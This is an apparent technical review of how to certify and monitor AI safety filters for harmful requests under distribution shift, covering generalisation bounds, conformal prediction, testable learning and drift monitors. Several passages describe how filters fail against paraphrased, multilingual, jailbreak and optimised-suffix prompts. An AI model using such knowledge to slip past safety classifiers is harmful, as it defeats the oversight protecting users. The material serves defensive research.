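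Chu also uses the certificate as a generalisation bound with no Rademacher complexity in it. Here the distance ε must cover the gap between the training sample and the distribution it came from, which shrinks only as m^(−1/n) for inputs with n dimensions. For 100,000 activation vectors with 4,096 dimensions, this is 0.997, and halving it would take 2^4096 times as many examples. (The rate would be better if the vectors effectively occupied far fewer dimensions.)

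For a network the size of GPT-3 and a billion examples, Chu gives the size factor as about 365 in standard bounds and 0.998 in the new bound. But the 0.998 must be multiplied by the loss's Lipschitz constant. With inputs of length at most 1, that constant is at least 1 if any example reaches the margin, so the result is close to vacuous.

### Perturbing every input

A limit on average displacement allows a few inputs to move a long way. A stricter assumption lets every input move, but none by more than a fixed radius, which ε now denotes. The filter's adversarial loss on an example is its largest loss at any point within this radius, with the label unchanged. If live inputs are training inputs displaced in this way, the error on Q is at most the average adversarial loss on P. The standard margin argument then applies with adversarial losses in place of ordinary ones:

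error on Q ≤ adversarial loss on the sample + 2·(adversarial Rademacher complexity) + confidence.

The adversarial Rademacher complexity is the Rademacher complexity of the class of adversarial losses. The bound no longer has a separate term for the mismatch, because the mismatch affects the measured loss and the complexity instead.

For the linear probe, limiting how far each input can move adds much less to the error bound than limiting only the average displacement, as the Wasserstein bound does. A displacement of at most 0.01 lowers any margin by at most 0.1, which adds at most 0.1 to an example's ramp loss and nothing if its margin is above 1.1. If 5% of the harmful training prompts have margins below 1.1, the measured loss rises by at most 0.5 percentage points. The complexity term rises by less than 0.1 points, so the total increase is about 0.6 points, compared with 10 under the Wasserstein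 bound.

Deep networks are harder to analyse because peeling removes one layer at a time and requires the inputs to stay fixed. The worst perturbation depends on all the layers, so removing one changes the inputs. Xiao and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing two networks at a single perturbed input. For a given example, let x̄ be the perturbed input where the network with the higher adversarial loss reaches that loss. The other network's adversarial loss is at least its ordinary loss at x̄, so the two adversarial losses differ by no more than the two ordinary losses at x̄.

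With this lemma, a list of representative weight matrices for each layer is enough to cover the whole class of adversarial losses. The resulting complexity is of order

(B + ε) · h · √(d ln d) · M_F(1)⋯M_F(d) / √m,

where h is again the width. The √d bound for ordinary losses has no factor of h. For 12 layers of Frobenius norm 1 and width 4,096, with 100,000 examples and ε = 0.01, the adversarial bound is about 71 before constants, while the ordinary complexity term was 0.03. The paper's lower bound, for some activation and dataset, has the same product of norms and the factor B + ε, but no width or depth factor. Much of the 71 may therefore come from the method of proof.

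In *Bridging the Gap*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024) removed the factor of h from the spectral version. For each layer, they built a list of matrices that is accurate at every permitted perturbation of the input, which let them reuse Maurey's lemma from the ordinary spectral bound. Their bound has the same form as an early version of Bartlett and colleagues' bound, with B replaced by the largest length of a perturbed input. If ε is 0.01 and B is 1, this replacement raises the complexity term by 1%.

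Good performance can be harder to achieve on perturbed inputs than on unperturbed ones, even when the bounds are similar. Xiao and colleagues' 2026 paper cites an image classifier that reached nearly 100% accuracy on perturbed training images but only 47% on perturbed test images. Later methods narrowed the gap to about 80% in training and 60% in testing. In the paper's own experiments, training on perturbed images also produced a larger product of weight norms relative to the margin, which raises both kinds of bound.

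The measured term is also a problem for deep filters, because finding the worst perturbation exactly is usually intractable, and a search that fails to find a damaging one doesn't prove that none exists. A developer can get a valid upper limit on the term by subtracting Lε from every margin. For the 12-layer network with spectral norms of 1.5 and a radius of 0.01, that means subtracting 1.3.

### Text, meaning and attention

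All of these bounds remain valid for text, even though text is discrete and changing a single word may move a prompt's vector a long way. They cover every point in a region, including the points that correspond to possible prompts. They may be very loose, though, because much of the worst-case movement they allow for may not correspond to any prompt.

Chu's theorem does not require the inputs to be vectors, so a developer could instead define distance as the number of changed words and let G(t) be the largest rise in loss from t changes. But if one changed word can turn a flagged request into a passed one, G(1) is already 1. The certificate then bounds the rise in the miss rate only by the average number of changed words per request.

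The distance between vectors also may not reflect a difference in harm. A request for instructions to make a poison and a request for instructions to detect it may have similar vectors. If such nearby inputs have opposite labels, a filter needs a large L/γ to separate them, which makes the bound loose. A harmful request and its translation into another language may have very different vectors. If users can move a request far by rewriting it, the assumption of a small distance is false for those users.

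This objection is weaker for a linear probe, because the score changes only when an input moves along the weight vector w. The developer can therefore measure the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of scores and ignore all other movement. This also avoids the problem of dimension, because samples estimate a distribution of single numbers well. But the developer still needs a sample of harmful live requests.

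A Lipschitz bound is hard to obtain for fine-tuned filters because standard dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant. Its relevance scores have the form XAXᵀ, where X holds the token vectors and A is a matrix of weights. Adding a displacement D to X changes the scores by DAXᵀ + XADᵀ + DADᵀ, which can grow without limit as X grows, even if D stays fixed.

The usual solution is to limit the size of X. If its norm is at most c, a displacement of norm t changes the relevance scores by at most (2ct + t²)‖A‖, and Chu derives a finite certificate for the attention weights from this. The assumption is reasonable because normalisation layers in transformers limit the length of token vectors. But the constant can be large. If 4,096 tokens have vectors of length 1, the norm of X can reach 64, and with ‖A‖ = 1 a displacement of 0.01 can change the relevance scores in one layer by 1.28,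 before later layers amplify the effect.

### A simulated model update

An update to the guarded model changes its activations, so a probe's inputs can move even when the text stays the same. This case is probably the most natural use of a bound on displacement, because each prompt has one vector before the update and one after.

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied this case by simulating drift rather than comparing two real versions of a model. They took 10,000 comments, half of them toxic, from Civil Comments, a public collection of news-site comments that crowdworkers had rated for toxicity. For each comment, they took the last token's vector from a small Qwen language model and scaled it to length 1. They trained a logistic regression (a linear scorer) on 7,000 of these vectors, then added artificial drift to the vectors of 2,000 test comments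 without retraining.

Their main measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one. It was between 0.85 and 0.90 without drift. They report a loss of less than 5% when the drift parameter σ was below 0.01, but near-random performance, about 0.50, when σ was above 0.02. The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so an operator who monitored confidence alone could have missed the failure.

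In the abstract, σ = 0.02 corresponds to a rotation of about 1°, but in the appendix σ has a different meaning for each of three kinds of drift. The table gives the displacement of a vector of length 1 with 896 coordinates, and the resulting change in score. It assumes, as the paper does, that the weight vector has length √896, or about 30.

| Drift at σ = 0.02 | Displacement | Angle | Typical change in score | Lipschitz limit on the change |
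|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise of size σ in every coordinate | 0.60 | 31° | 0.6 | 18 |
| One fixed shift of length σ for all inputs | 0.02 | 1.1° | 0.02 | 0.6 |
| Rotation towards a random direction | 0.03 | 1.8° | 0.03 | 0.9 |

The figure of 1° therefore fits the fixed shift but not the independent noise, which moves each vector by 60% of its length. The fixed shift also adds almost the same amount to every score, so it should barely change the order of the scores or the ROC-AUC. Its formula does not explain why all three kinds of drift reduced ROC-AUC to between 0.46 and 0.52 at the largest σ, as Sahoo and colleagues report.

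The table also shows how pessimistic a Lipschitz bound can be. The bound assumes the whole displacement is along the weight vector, but random noise in 896 dimensions is almost perpendicular to that vector, so the typical change in score is 30 times smaller than the bound.

The paper attributes the collapse to noise in the score becoming comparable to the score, which it takes to be about 1. But noise of size 0.6 would reverse the sign of such a score only about 5% of the time. A better explanation may be that the classifier first divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. The coordinates of a vector of length 1 have a typical size of only 1/30, so this step multiplies the noise by about 30 or more. A weight norm measured after this scaling can't be combined with a displacement measured before it.

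Large effective weights still would not explain why the failure was so sudden. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve, independent noise that lowers ROC-AUC from 0.85 to 0.80 at σ = 0.01 would lower it to about 0.72 at σ = 0.02, well above chance. The experiment supports the general claim that a frozen linear filter can fail when its inputs move, but it is weak evidence for a threshold at 1° or for the effect of real updates. Sahoo and colleagues list the size of drift in production as unknown.

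They also report that toxic and harmless comments were about 20% less separable in an instruction-tuned model than in a base model. They attribute this to alignment training, but the tuned model had 4 billion parameters and the base model had 0.6 billion, so model size could also be responsible.

*When Safety Geometry Collapses* reports that fine-tuning the safety classifier Granite Guardian on harmless data reduced its refusal rate from 85% to 0%. The fine-tuning changed the classifier's weights, so a bound on how far its inputs can move would not have covered this failure.

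A developer can measure the drift from a real model update by running the same labelled prompts through the old and new versions. Pairing each prompt's two vectors gives a coupling, so the average distance between paired vectors is an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance between the two sets. But the developer can also run the filter on the new vectors and count its mistakes against the labels, which requires no Lipschitz constant.

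## The case for certifying the finished classifier on held-out data

Once training is over, the developer can bound the filter's error just by counting its mistakes on fresh labelled prompts, whatever the filter's depth or weights. On this view, norm bounds are correct but solve a harder problem than the developer has, because they must cover every filter that training might have produced and the developer cares only about the finished one.

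### The held-out bound

Suppose a developer sets aside n harmful prompts, trains the filter without them, and finds that it misses k of them. Here n no longer means the number of features. Let p be the filter's true miss rate on the distribution that the prompts came from. Because the filter is already fixed, if the prompts are independent draws, it misses each one independently with probability p.

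Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, sets the upper limit on p at the largest value for which the probability of k or fewer misses is at least δ. This limit is too low only when the number of misses is unusually small, which happens with probability at most δ.

A formula that needs no computer follows from Markov's inequality. For any t > 0,

probability of k or fewer misses ≤ e^(tk) · (p·e^(−t) + 1 − p)^n.

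If k/n is below p, the best choice of t makes the right-hand side at most e^(−2n(p − k/n)²), which is Hoeffding's inequality. Setting this equal to δ and solving for p gives, with probability at least 1−δ,

miss rate ≤ k/n + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

If a classifier misses 100 of 10,000 harmful prompts and δ = 0.05, the upper limit on its miss rate is 1% plus 1.2 percentage points, or about 2.2%. The exact binomial calculation lowers that limit to about 1.2%.

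Hoeffding's inequality is loosest when misses are very rare. If the filter misses none of 3,000 prompts, the inequality gives an upper limit of 2.2% on its miss rate, at 95% confidence. The exact limit is much lower. A filter with miss rate p catches all 3,000 prompts with probability (1 − p)^3000, which is below 0.05 once p exceeds about 0.1%. *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) gives the exact limit for n prompts with no misses, at confidence 1 − δ, as 1 − exp(−ln(1/δ)/n). Langford warns against the common practice of reporting the measured rate plus or minus two standard deviations, because that interval has zero width when no errors are observed.

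Hoeffding's formula gives the same margin of 1.2 percentage points for the probe, which has 5,377 parameters, and for Llama Guard 3, which has 8.03 billion. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) compares this formula with a uniform bound for linear classifiers based on VC dimension. For the probe and 10,000 examples, the uniform bound adds 3.2 to the measured error rate, which makes it vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

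Langford's only unverifiable assumption is that the examples are independent draws from the distribution in question. If the 10,000 prompts are really 1,000 invented situations with ten similar requests each, the developer can safely count only 1,000 independent draws, which raises the added term from 1.2 to 3.9 percentage points.

*Explaining generalization in deep learning* calls the held-out bound rudimentary. The bound doesn't explain why a network generalises or help in choosing a design before training, and a norm-based theory is attractive mainly because it offers both. An operator who only wants to know how often a particular filter fails doesn't need the explanation or the design guidance.

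### Using one test set many times

The calculation treats the filter as fixed before anyone looks at the test prompts. Choosing from a list of filters written down in advance loosens the bound only slightly, with the added term rising from 1.2 to 2.2 points for 1,000 filters. The calculation no longer applies once test results influence which filter the developer builds next.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 worthless filters on 10,000 prompts, and each filter in effect tosses a coin for every prompt. The developer reverses the verdicts of the filters that were wrong more than half the time, then combines all 1,000 by majority vote. Each filter now agrees with the test labels slightly more than half the time by luck, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The combined filter is wrong on only about 40% of the test prompts, and the held-out formula would put its true error at no more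 than about 41%, but its true error is 50%. The test results could have led to any of 2^1000 combined filters, so a valid bound that covers all of them has to add 19 percentage points to the test error instead of 1.2.

Real developers do something similar, if less extreme, when they adjust a prompt or a threshold after each disappointing test. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proposes a partial remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, through which developers must make all their queries to the held-out set. For each query, Thresholdout compares the averages on the training and held-out sets. If the two are close, it returns the training average, which reveals very little about the held-out data. Otherwise it returns a noisy held-out average and deducts one from a fixed budget. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that the number of bad hypotheses this method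 can handle grows only with the square of the size of the held-out set.

Keeping a sealed test set for the final filter is simpler, but the developer must replace it after each round of changes based on its results, and new harmful prompts are expensive.

### A certificate for every nearby distribution

A held-out bound covers only the distribution P that supplied the test prompts. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2022) extends the bound to every distribution Q within a chosen Hellinger distance ρ of P. The square of this distance is 1 minus the sum of √(P(z)·Q(z)) over all examples z, with an integral in place of the sum for continuous data. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

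For a loss between 0 and 1 with mean μ and variance s² on P, the certificate is

average loss on Q ≤ μ + 2C·s + ρ²(2 − ρ²)·(1 − μ − s²/(1 − μ)), where C = ρ(1 − ρ²)√(2 − ρ²).

If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, s² is μ(1 − μ), the last bracket becomes 1 − 2μ, and the formula holds as long as ρ² ≤ 1 − √μ. For a miss rate μ of 1% and ρ = 0.1, the second term is 2.78 percentage points and the third is 1.95, so the miss rate on Q is at most 5.7%.

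The proof represents each distribution as a vector of length 1 whose entries are the square roots of the probabilities. The miss rate on P is sin²a, where a is the angle between P's vector and the space of vectors that put all their weight on requests the filter catches. The angle between the vectors of P and Q is at most b, where cos b = 1 − ρ². The angle for Q is therefore at most a + b, so its miss rate is at most sin²(a + b). In the example, a is 5.7° and b is 8.1°.

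This limit rises with the miss rate on P, so the developer can use the held-out limit in place of the unknown true rate. With a held-out limit of 2.2%, the limit at ρ = 0.1 is 8.2%. For losses that are not simple counts, Weber and colleagues give a version that uses a sample to bound the mean and the variance separately.

The certificate depends on the filter only through its losses, so the filter's size is irrelevant. Weber and colleagues computed certificates for EfficientNet-B7, a large image classifier, and for BERT, a language model they tested on Yelp reviews. In a synthetic comparison, two certificates based on Wasserstein distance became looser as the network grew deeper or wider, while the certificate from Weber and colleagues hardly changed.

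The researchers also tested a classifier of handwritten digits that had learned to rely on colour. In training, low digits were green and high digits red, and the classifier separated them perfectly. They then mixed in digits with the colours swapped, and the classifier failed on those. If it misclassifies every swapped digit and these make up 10% of the mixture, the Hellinger distance between the original data and the mixture is 0.23, and the certificate's limit equals the true error of 10%. No limit based only on that distance and the original error can be tighter.

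The certificate is much looser when the share of harmful examples changes. If a filter with 1% error moves from a balanced test set to traffic in which one request in 1,000 is harmful, the Hellinger distance is 0.52 and the certified overall error is 57%, even if the distributions of harmful and harmless requests are each unchanged. The developer therefore has to certify the miss rate and the false alarm rate separately, as with total variation.

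Choosing ρ is the main difficulty. Weber and colleagues say that estimating the Hellinger distance from data is still largely an open problem. A developer can plot the certified miss rate against ρ, but the plot doesn't show which value of ρ live traffic will reach.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the 1990s, chooses a threshold that comes with a guarantee, instead of bounding the error at a given threshold. A developer can use it to control a filter's false alarm rate.

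1. Freeze the filter, so that its scores no longer change.
2. Collect n harmless inputs that played no part in training, and score them. These are the calibration set.
3. When a new input x arrives, count the calibration inputs that score at least as high as x.
4. Add 1 to the count and divide by n + 1. The result is the conformal p-value of x.
5. Flag x if its p-value is at most α, the target false alarm rate.

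With 999 calibration inputs and α = 1%, the filter flags a new input only if its score is among the ten highest of the 1,000. If the new input is harmless and comes from the same source as the calibration inputs, its score is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 10 in 1,000, and ties can only lower it.

The argument requires the calibration inputs and the new input to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. This is a weaker condition than Langford's, because independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are some dependent draws.

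The guarantee is also weaker in that it averages over the choice of calibration set, whereas the held-out bound holds with 95% confidence for the particular filter and threshold. With 999 calibration inputs and no ties, the false alarm rate a developer actually gets has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points around a mean of 1%.

Conformal prediction can also control the miss rate if the calibration inputs are harmful and the filter passes only inputs whose scores rank among the lowest. The developer then cannot control false alarms. Conformal prediction moves the threshold but cannot make the scores better at separating harmful from harmless inputs.

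### ConformalGuard and a change of mail source

Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, applied this procedure to email filters, which face a similar problem to filters on AI systems. They used 39,935 public emails and three scorers: a fine-tuned BERT, and Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o with a fixed instruction. They calibrated on 2,000 legitimate emails with a target false alarm rate of 0.01, and compared the result with ordinary threshold tuning on validation data.

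| Scorer | False alarm rate, tuned | False alarm rate, conformal | Share of bad mail caught, tuned | Share of bad mail caught, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.008 | 0.006 | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.040 | 0.008 | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.015 | 0.001 | 88.7% | 56.4% |

The two prompted models returned only 11 and 10 different scores, which left few possible thresholds, and the next stricter one could be far too strict. Averaging three randomised runs of GPT-4o produced 105 different scores and raised the share caught to 73.2%, with a false alarm rate of 0.005. Bista and colleagues would reject the single-run GPT-4o filter for this use.

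In these tests, the calibration and test emails came from the same mixture of sources. The researchers then calibrated BERT on legitimate mail from Enron, an American energy company, and tested it on 801 legitimate emails from SpamAssassin, a public collection. Its false alarm rate was 0.021, twice the target. The rate had been 0.011 when both sets came from SpamAssassin, so chance in the test sample explains little of the rise. When the sources were swapped, GPT-4o's rate was 0.017. Claude's rate stayed below 0.01 in both directions.

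This is consistent with the theory, which bounds the false alarm rate by α plus the total variation distance between the old and new legitimate mail. But that distance was probably close to 1, since a simple text classifier could identify an email's source with 97.7% accuracy. The bound was therefore far above the actual result, and it could not be used to predict which scorer would exceed the target.

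The experiment concerns false alarms. When harm is rare, an operator can already limit these by counting flags. A conformal guarantee would be more valuable for misses, but it would require attackers' requests to be exchangeable with the developer's collection of harmful prompts, and attackers who deliberately look for gaps in the filter violate that condition.

### Weighting the calibration set

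Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* how to restore the guarantee under that kind of shift. Each input, including the new one being tested, gets a weight equal to its density in live traffic divided by its density in the calibration source. The new input's p-value is a fraction. The numerator is the new input's weight plus the weights of the calibration inputs that score at least as high, and the denominator is the total weight of the new input and all the calibration inputs.

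For example, suppose a developer has 999 harmless calibration prompts, of which 99 are about coding. Coding makes up 10% of the calibration source but 50% of harmless live traffic, so coding prompts have weight 5 and the others 5/9. When a new coding prompt arrives, only nine calibration prompts score at least as high, all of them about coding. Its unweighted p-value is 10/1,000, or 1%, so a filter with α = 1% would flag it. Its weighted p-value is 50/1,000, or 5%, so the filter lets it through.

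The weights reduce the effective number of examples, as they do in importance-weighted training. A common rule of thumb estimates this number by squaring the sum of the weights and dividing by the sum of the squared weights. In the example, the 999 prompts are equivalent to about 360 unweighted ones.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with five input variables. They built prediction intervals that should contain the true value 90% of the time and averaged the results over 5,000 random splits of the data. The intervals contained the true value 90.2% of the time without a shift and 82.2% of the time after an artificial shift in the inputs. Weighting by the true ratio raised this to 90.8%.

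The proof requires knowing the ratio, at least up to a constant factor. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) assumes the same for covariate shift, and *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) calls this the key assumption of the method. In practice, one can train a classifier to tell calibration inputs from live ones and weight each input by the classifier's odds that it is live. In the wing experiment, estimated weights worked as well as the true ones, giving 91.0% coverage.

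The conditions in that experiment favoured estimation, because there were only five variables and the artificial shift had exactly the form that logistic regression, one of the two estimators, assumes. Even so, the other estimator, a random forest, sometimes gave a point a probability of exactly 1 of being live. This implies an infinite weight, so the researchers capped the probabilities at 0.99.

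Prompts and activation vectors have thousands of dimensions, so it is often easy to tell two sources apart. An estimated probability of 97.7% already implies a weight of about 42, and a few examples with weights this large can dominate the calibration set. A monitor that depends on estimated ratios can fail for the same reason.

### Certify or refuse

A filter can act automatically when its score is clear and send the remaining cases to a human reviewer. Selective risk control bounds the errors among the automatic decisions.

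Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, use e-values to limit the average loss from trusting the filter. Let L be the loss, between 0 and 1, from trusting the filter on an input. Their method uses the calibration data to compute a non-negative number E for that input such that the average of L·E is at most 1. If the system trusts the filter only when E is at least 1/α, its loss is never more than α·L·E, so its average loss is at most α. This average counts inputs sent to review as zero loss. A second version controls the average loss per automatic verdict, and both versions extend to covariate shift with density-ratio weights.

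A system can satisfy a guarantee on risk alone by sending almost every input to review. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) therefore certifies both the risk and the share of inputs accepted, but it does not claim robustness to distribution shift.

*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) extends certification on held-out data to distribution shift. The operator sets a maximum error rate for automatic verdicts and a minimum share of live traffic that must receive them. The method tests a list of thresholds fixed in advance, using labelled examples from the original source to check the error rate and unlabelled live inputs to check the share. It returns a threshold that passes both tests, or issues no certificate if none does.

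The number of examples needed grows quickly as the certified share approaches the largest share that the filter could handle at the required error rate. If that limit is 60%, certifying 59% takes about four times as many examples as certifying 58%.

Liu and colleagues assume that the density ratio never exceeds a known cap. They prove that no valid method based on the cap alone can reliably find a certificate whenever one exists, however much data it uses. Their practical method also assumes that the inputs fall into a fixed number of groups and that the ratio is constant within each group.

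The methods were tested in 1,024 simulated settings. The method issued certificates in 583 settings with the true ratio, but in only 8 with ratios estimated by group. The audit found no violations in either case. Ordinary weighted conformal prediction, which doesn't guarantee a minimum share of automatic verdicts, showed statistically significant violations in 40 settings. On a real shift, from questions about Wikipedia articles to questions about news stories, the practical version issued no certificate. A later diagnosis suggested that the system could not achieve the required share of automatic verdicts at that error rate.

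Only 8 certificates in 1,024 settings is a poor result, even though an operator may reasonably prefer no certificate to a false one. The drop from 583 certificates to 8 comes from not knowing the density ratio.

### The mismatch term remains

Defenders of norm bounds can object that these methods all still depend on assumptions about live traffic. The Hellinger certificate needs a radius, conformal prediction needs exchangeability, and the weighted methods need a good density ratio. For harmful requests, nobody can check these assumptions without finding and labelling such requests in live traffic.

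The reply is that norm bounds need the same assumptions and also include a complexity term. In the running example, the norm bound guarantees only that the linear probe's miss rate on P is at most 11.8%. If the probe misses 1% of 10,000 held-out harmful prompts, the held-out bound is 2.2%. The table applies the mismatch bounds to both figures for the same two shifts as before (either harmful requests are concentrated on one quarter of the training distribution, or 5% of them are of a new kind).

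| Bound on the mismatch | One quarter, from 11.8% | One quarter, from 2.2% | 5% new, from 11.8% | 5% new, from 2.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 87% | 77% | 17% | 7% |
| Cap on the density ratio | 47% | 9% | none | none |
| Chi-squared | 69% | 30% | none | none |
| Hellinger | 97% | 87% | 30% | 13% |

Certifying the finished classifier on held-out data removes the complexity term from the bound. This helps most when the bound uses a cap on the density ratio, because the cap multiplies the starting error. It helps little when the mismatch is large, as in the first shift under total variation. The Hellinger certificate gives a limit for both shifts, unlike the density-ratio bounds, but total variation gives a lower limit each time.

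Certifying the finished classifier on held-out data helps most when the developer labels live traffic directly. In the running example, 100,000 random live requests include only about 100 harmful ones, too few for the probe's norm bound to be useful. If the finished filter misses one of those 100, the exact held-out upper limit on its live miss rate is 4.7%. This limit needs no mismatch term because the sample comes from live traffic.

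This assumes that the reviewers recognise harmful requests the filter has passed. If they overlook the same requests as the filter, the count of misses will be too low. The limit also applies only to the period the sample came from, and attackers can change their requests as soon as that period ends.

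## The case for testing live traffic instead of assuming it is close

The developer has to supply the distances, density-ratio caps and radii, and has no good way of checking them. Some theorists therefore do not assume any limit on the mismatch between training data and live traffic. Their algorithms examine unlabelled live traffic and then return either a guarantee or none. Monitors only raise an alarm when the traffic changes.

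### Accept or reject

In testable learning with distribution shift, an algorithm receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q. It either rejects, or accepts and outputs a predictor h. Chandrasekaran and colleagues require two conditions, each with probability at least 1−δ:

- Soundness: if the algorithm accepts, the loss of h on Q is at most opt + λ + ε.
- Completeness: if the inputs have the same distribution in P and Q, the algorithm accepts.

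Here opt is the lowest loss on P that any predictor in the class achieves, λ is again the smallest sum of losses on P and Q for a single predictor, and ε is a tolerance the developer chooses. Neither condition is of much use alone, because an algorithm that always rejected would be sound and one that always accepted would be complete. Soundness must hold however far the live inputs have shifted.

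### What the tester compares

The loss here is the root mean square of y − h(x). Let f* be the predictor that achieves λ. By the triangle inequality, the loss of h on Q is at most the loss of f* on Q plus the root-mean-square difference between h and f* on Q. The tester has to limit that difference without knowing f*.

Suppose h and f* are both weighted sums of the same features. Their difference is then also such a sum, and its mean square depends only on the weights and the average product of each pair of features. The tester computes the matrix of these averages on training inputs and again on live inputs. If no choice of weights gives a mean square more than 1+τ times as large on live inputs as on training inputs, the difference between h and f* grows by a factor of at most √(1+τ), whatever f* is. On P, that difference is at most the sum of the two predictors' losses. For small τ, the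 total comes to about opt + λ.

This tester compares two matrices using ordinary linear algebra, so it can certify that traffic is close enough, which practical estimates of the distance D cannot do.

A polynomial in a network's inputs can approximate the network and, unlike the network itself, is a weighted sum of a fixed list of features. The difficulty is that this list can be very long, since an activation vector with 4,096 coordinates has about 12 trillion products of up to four coordinates. Chandrasekaran and colleagues instead build a much shorter list from the sampled training and live inputs, and compare the matrices on fresh samples.

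Their results cover networks of any fixed depth with Lipschitz activations. The training inputs must have light tails. In the bounded case they must also be hypercontractive, which roughly means that polynomials of the inputs rarely take values far above their typical size. Otherwise the tester might reject traffic that hadn't changed. For networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units and bounded inputs, the running time is polynomial in the input dimension and 1/ε. For general Lipschitz networks it includes a factor of about 2^(k√k·2^(d−1)/ε), where k is the number of units in the first hidden layer and d is the number of layers. With ten units, two layers and ε = 0.1, this factor is about 2^632. The running time is an upper limit, so a faster algorithm may exist.

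A bound on squared loss also gives only a weak bound on the error rate. If harmful prompts have label 1, harmless ones have label 0 and the filter flags outputs above 0.5, every mistake adds at least 0.25 to the squared error. The error rate is therefore at most four times the mean squared error. With opt = 0.1, λ = 0.2 and ε = 0.05, the root mean squared error is guaranteed to be at most 0.35, so the error rate is guaranteed only to be at most 4 × 0.35² = 49%.

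### Rejecting single requests

Rejecting all live traffic because some of it looks new is drastic. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, study a finer alternative called PQ learning. The algorithm outputs a classifier and a selector, and the selector decides for each request whether to trust the classifier. The selector may reject at most a share η of training inputs. The share of live requests that the selector accepts and the classifier gets wrong is at most

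λ_Q + (λ_P + opt)/η + ε,

where λ_P and λ_Q are the two parts of λ. If opt, λ_P and λ_Q are each 0.5% and η is 10%, this is 10.5% plus ε. Much of that cost is unavoidable. In some simple cases, any such algorithm must have either an error or a rejection rate of order √λ_P, which is about 7% here.

The definition doesn't limit how many live requests the selector rejects. The selector rejects at most a fraction η + t of them if their distribution is within total variation distance t of the training distribution, but it may reject all of them if they are all new.

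The method relies on using error on P to bound error on Q. Here 1 means "flag" and 0 means "pass", f is the trained classifier, and f* is the one that achieves λ. The rate at which f flags and f* passes is the average of f(x)·(1 − f*(x)). Suppose a polynomial p lies below f* everywhere and is close to it on average over the training inputs. Replacing f* with p cannot lower the average, and it gives a combination of averages of single terms of the polynomial, some of them multiplied by f(x). Those multiplied by f(x) are the Chow parameters of f. If all these averages match between training and live inputs, the disagreement rate on live traffic is at most slightly above the rate in training. A polynomial above f* gives a similar bound on the rate at which f passes and f* flags.

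Exact matching is too strict a requirement for a selector. Suppose training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, live inputs lie between 0 and 1, and f flags everything above 0. Then f flags half of the training inputs and all of the live ones, and a selector can't remove that difference without rejecting much of the training distribution. Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore require only that the live averages of non-negative polynomials, weighted by f or by 1 − f, are not too many times larger than the training averages. Their procedure searches for a polynomial that violates this condition, rejects the inputs on which it is largest, and repeats. Each round removes a larger share of live inputs than of training inputs, so the procedure rejects few training inputs overall.

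The 2026 method also gives a tolerant version of the accept-or-reject test, which must accept whenever the total variation distance between the two input distributions is below a set level. Ordinary completeness requires acceptance only when the distributions are identical, so an algorithm could satisfy it and still reject almost all real traffic.

### How far this is from a deployed filter

The 2026 results cover Boolean formulas, shallow circuits and combinations of a fixed number of linear classifiers, when the training inputs follow a known kind of distribution such as random bits or a bell curve. A linear probe is a single linear classifier, so it belongs to one of these classes. But nobody has shown that activation vectors follow such a distribution, and neither paper covers a fine-tuned transformer. The algorithms also train their own predictor by fitting polynomials, so a company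 could not use them to certify a filter it already has, such as Llama Guard 3.

The tester's guarantee is weaker when harmful requests are rare, just as the total variation bound was. If users replace every harmful request with a new kind, the overall distribution barely changes, so a tolerant tester will usually have to accept, even if the filter misses all the new requests. To certify the miss rate, the developer would have to run the tester on a sample of live harmful requests.

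### Monitors that watch the scores

A monitor can run beside any filter, because it needs only the filter's outputs. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested one on Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and two 86-million-parameter classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a different kind. The study tested each of the four classifiers with five kinds of shift, 20 random seeds and two window sizes, for a total of 800 combinations.

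The monitor used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap, across all possible thresholds, between the share of recent scores below the threshold and the share of reference scores below it. Leong compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200, and set the alarm level using 50 streams without a shift.

The monitor succeeded in 694 of 800 cells, or 86.8%. Success meant raising an alarm after the shift began and none on a paired stream without a shift. The mean delay was 39.7 inputs with windows of 100 and 45.6 with windows of 200. The monitor eventually raised an alarm on all 800 shifted streams, so the 106 failures were false alarms, either before the shift or on the paired stream.

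The table gives the mean delay in inputs over both window sizes.

| Shift | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts paraphrased by GPT-4o | 28 | 35 | 70 | 86 |
| Prompts in mixed languages | 32 | 33 | 94 | 83 |
| Harmful text inside long documents | 25 | 30 | 47 | 44 |
| Public jailbreak prompts | 24 | 25 | 42 | 28 |
| Prompts with optimised suffixes | 37 | 25 | 28 | 28 |

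No classifier was quickest throughout, so a company can't tune a monitor on one filter and reuse the setting on another.

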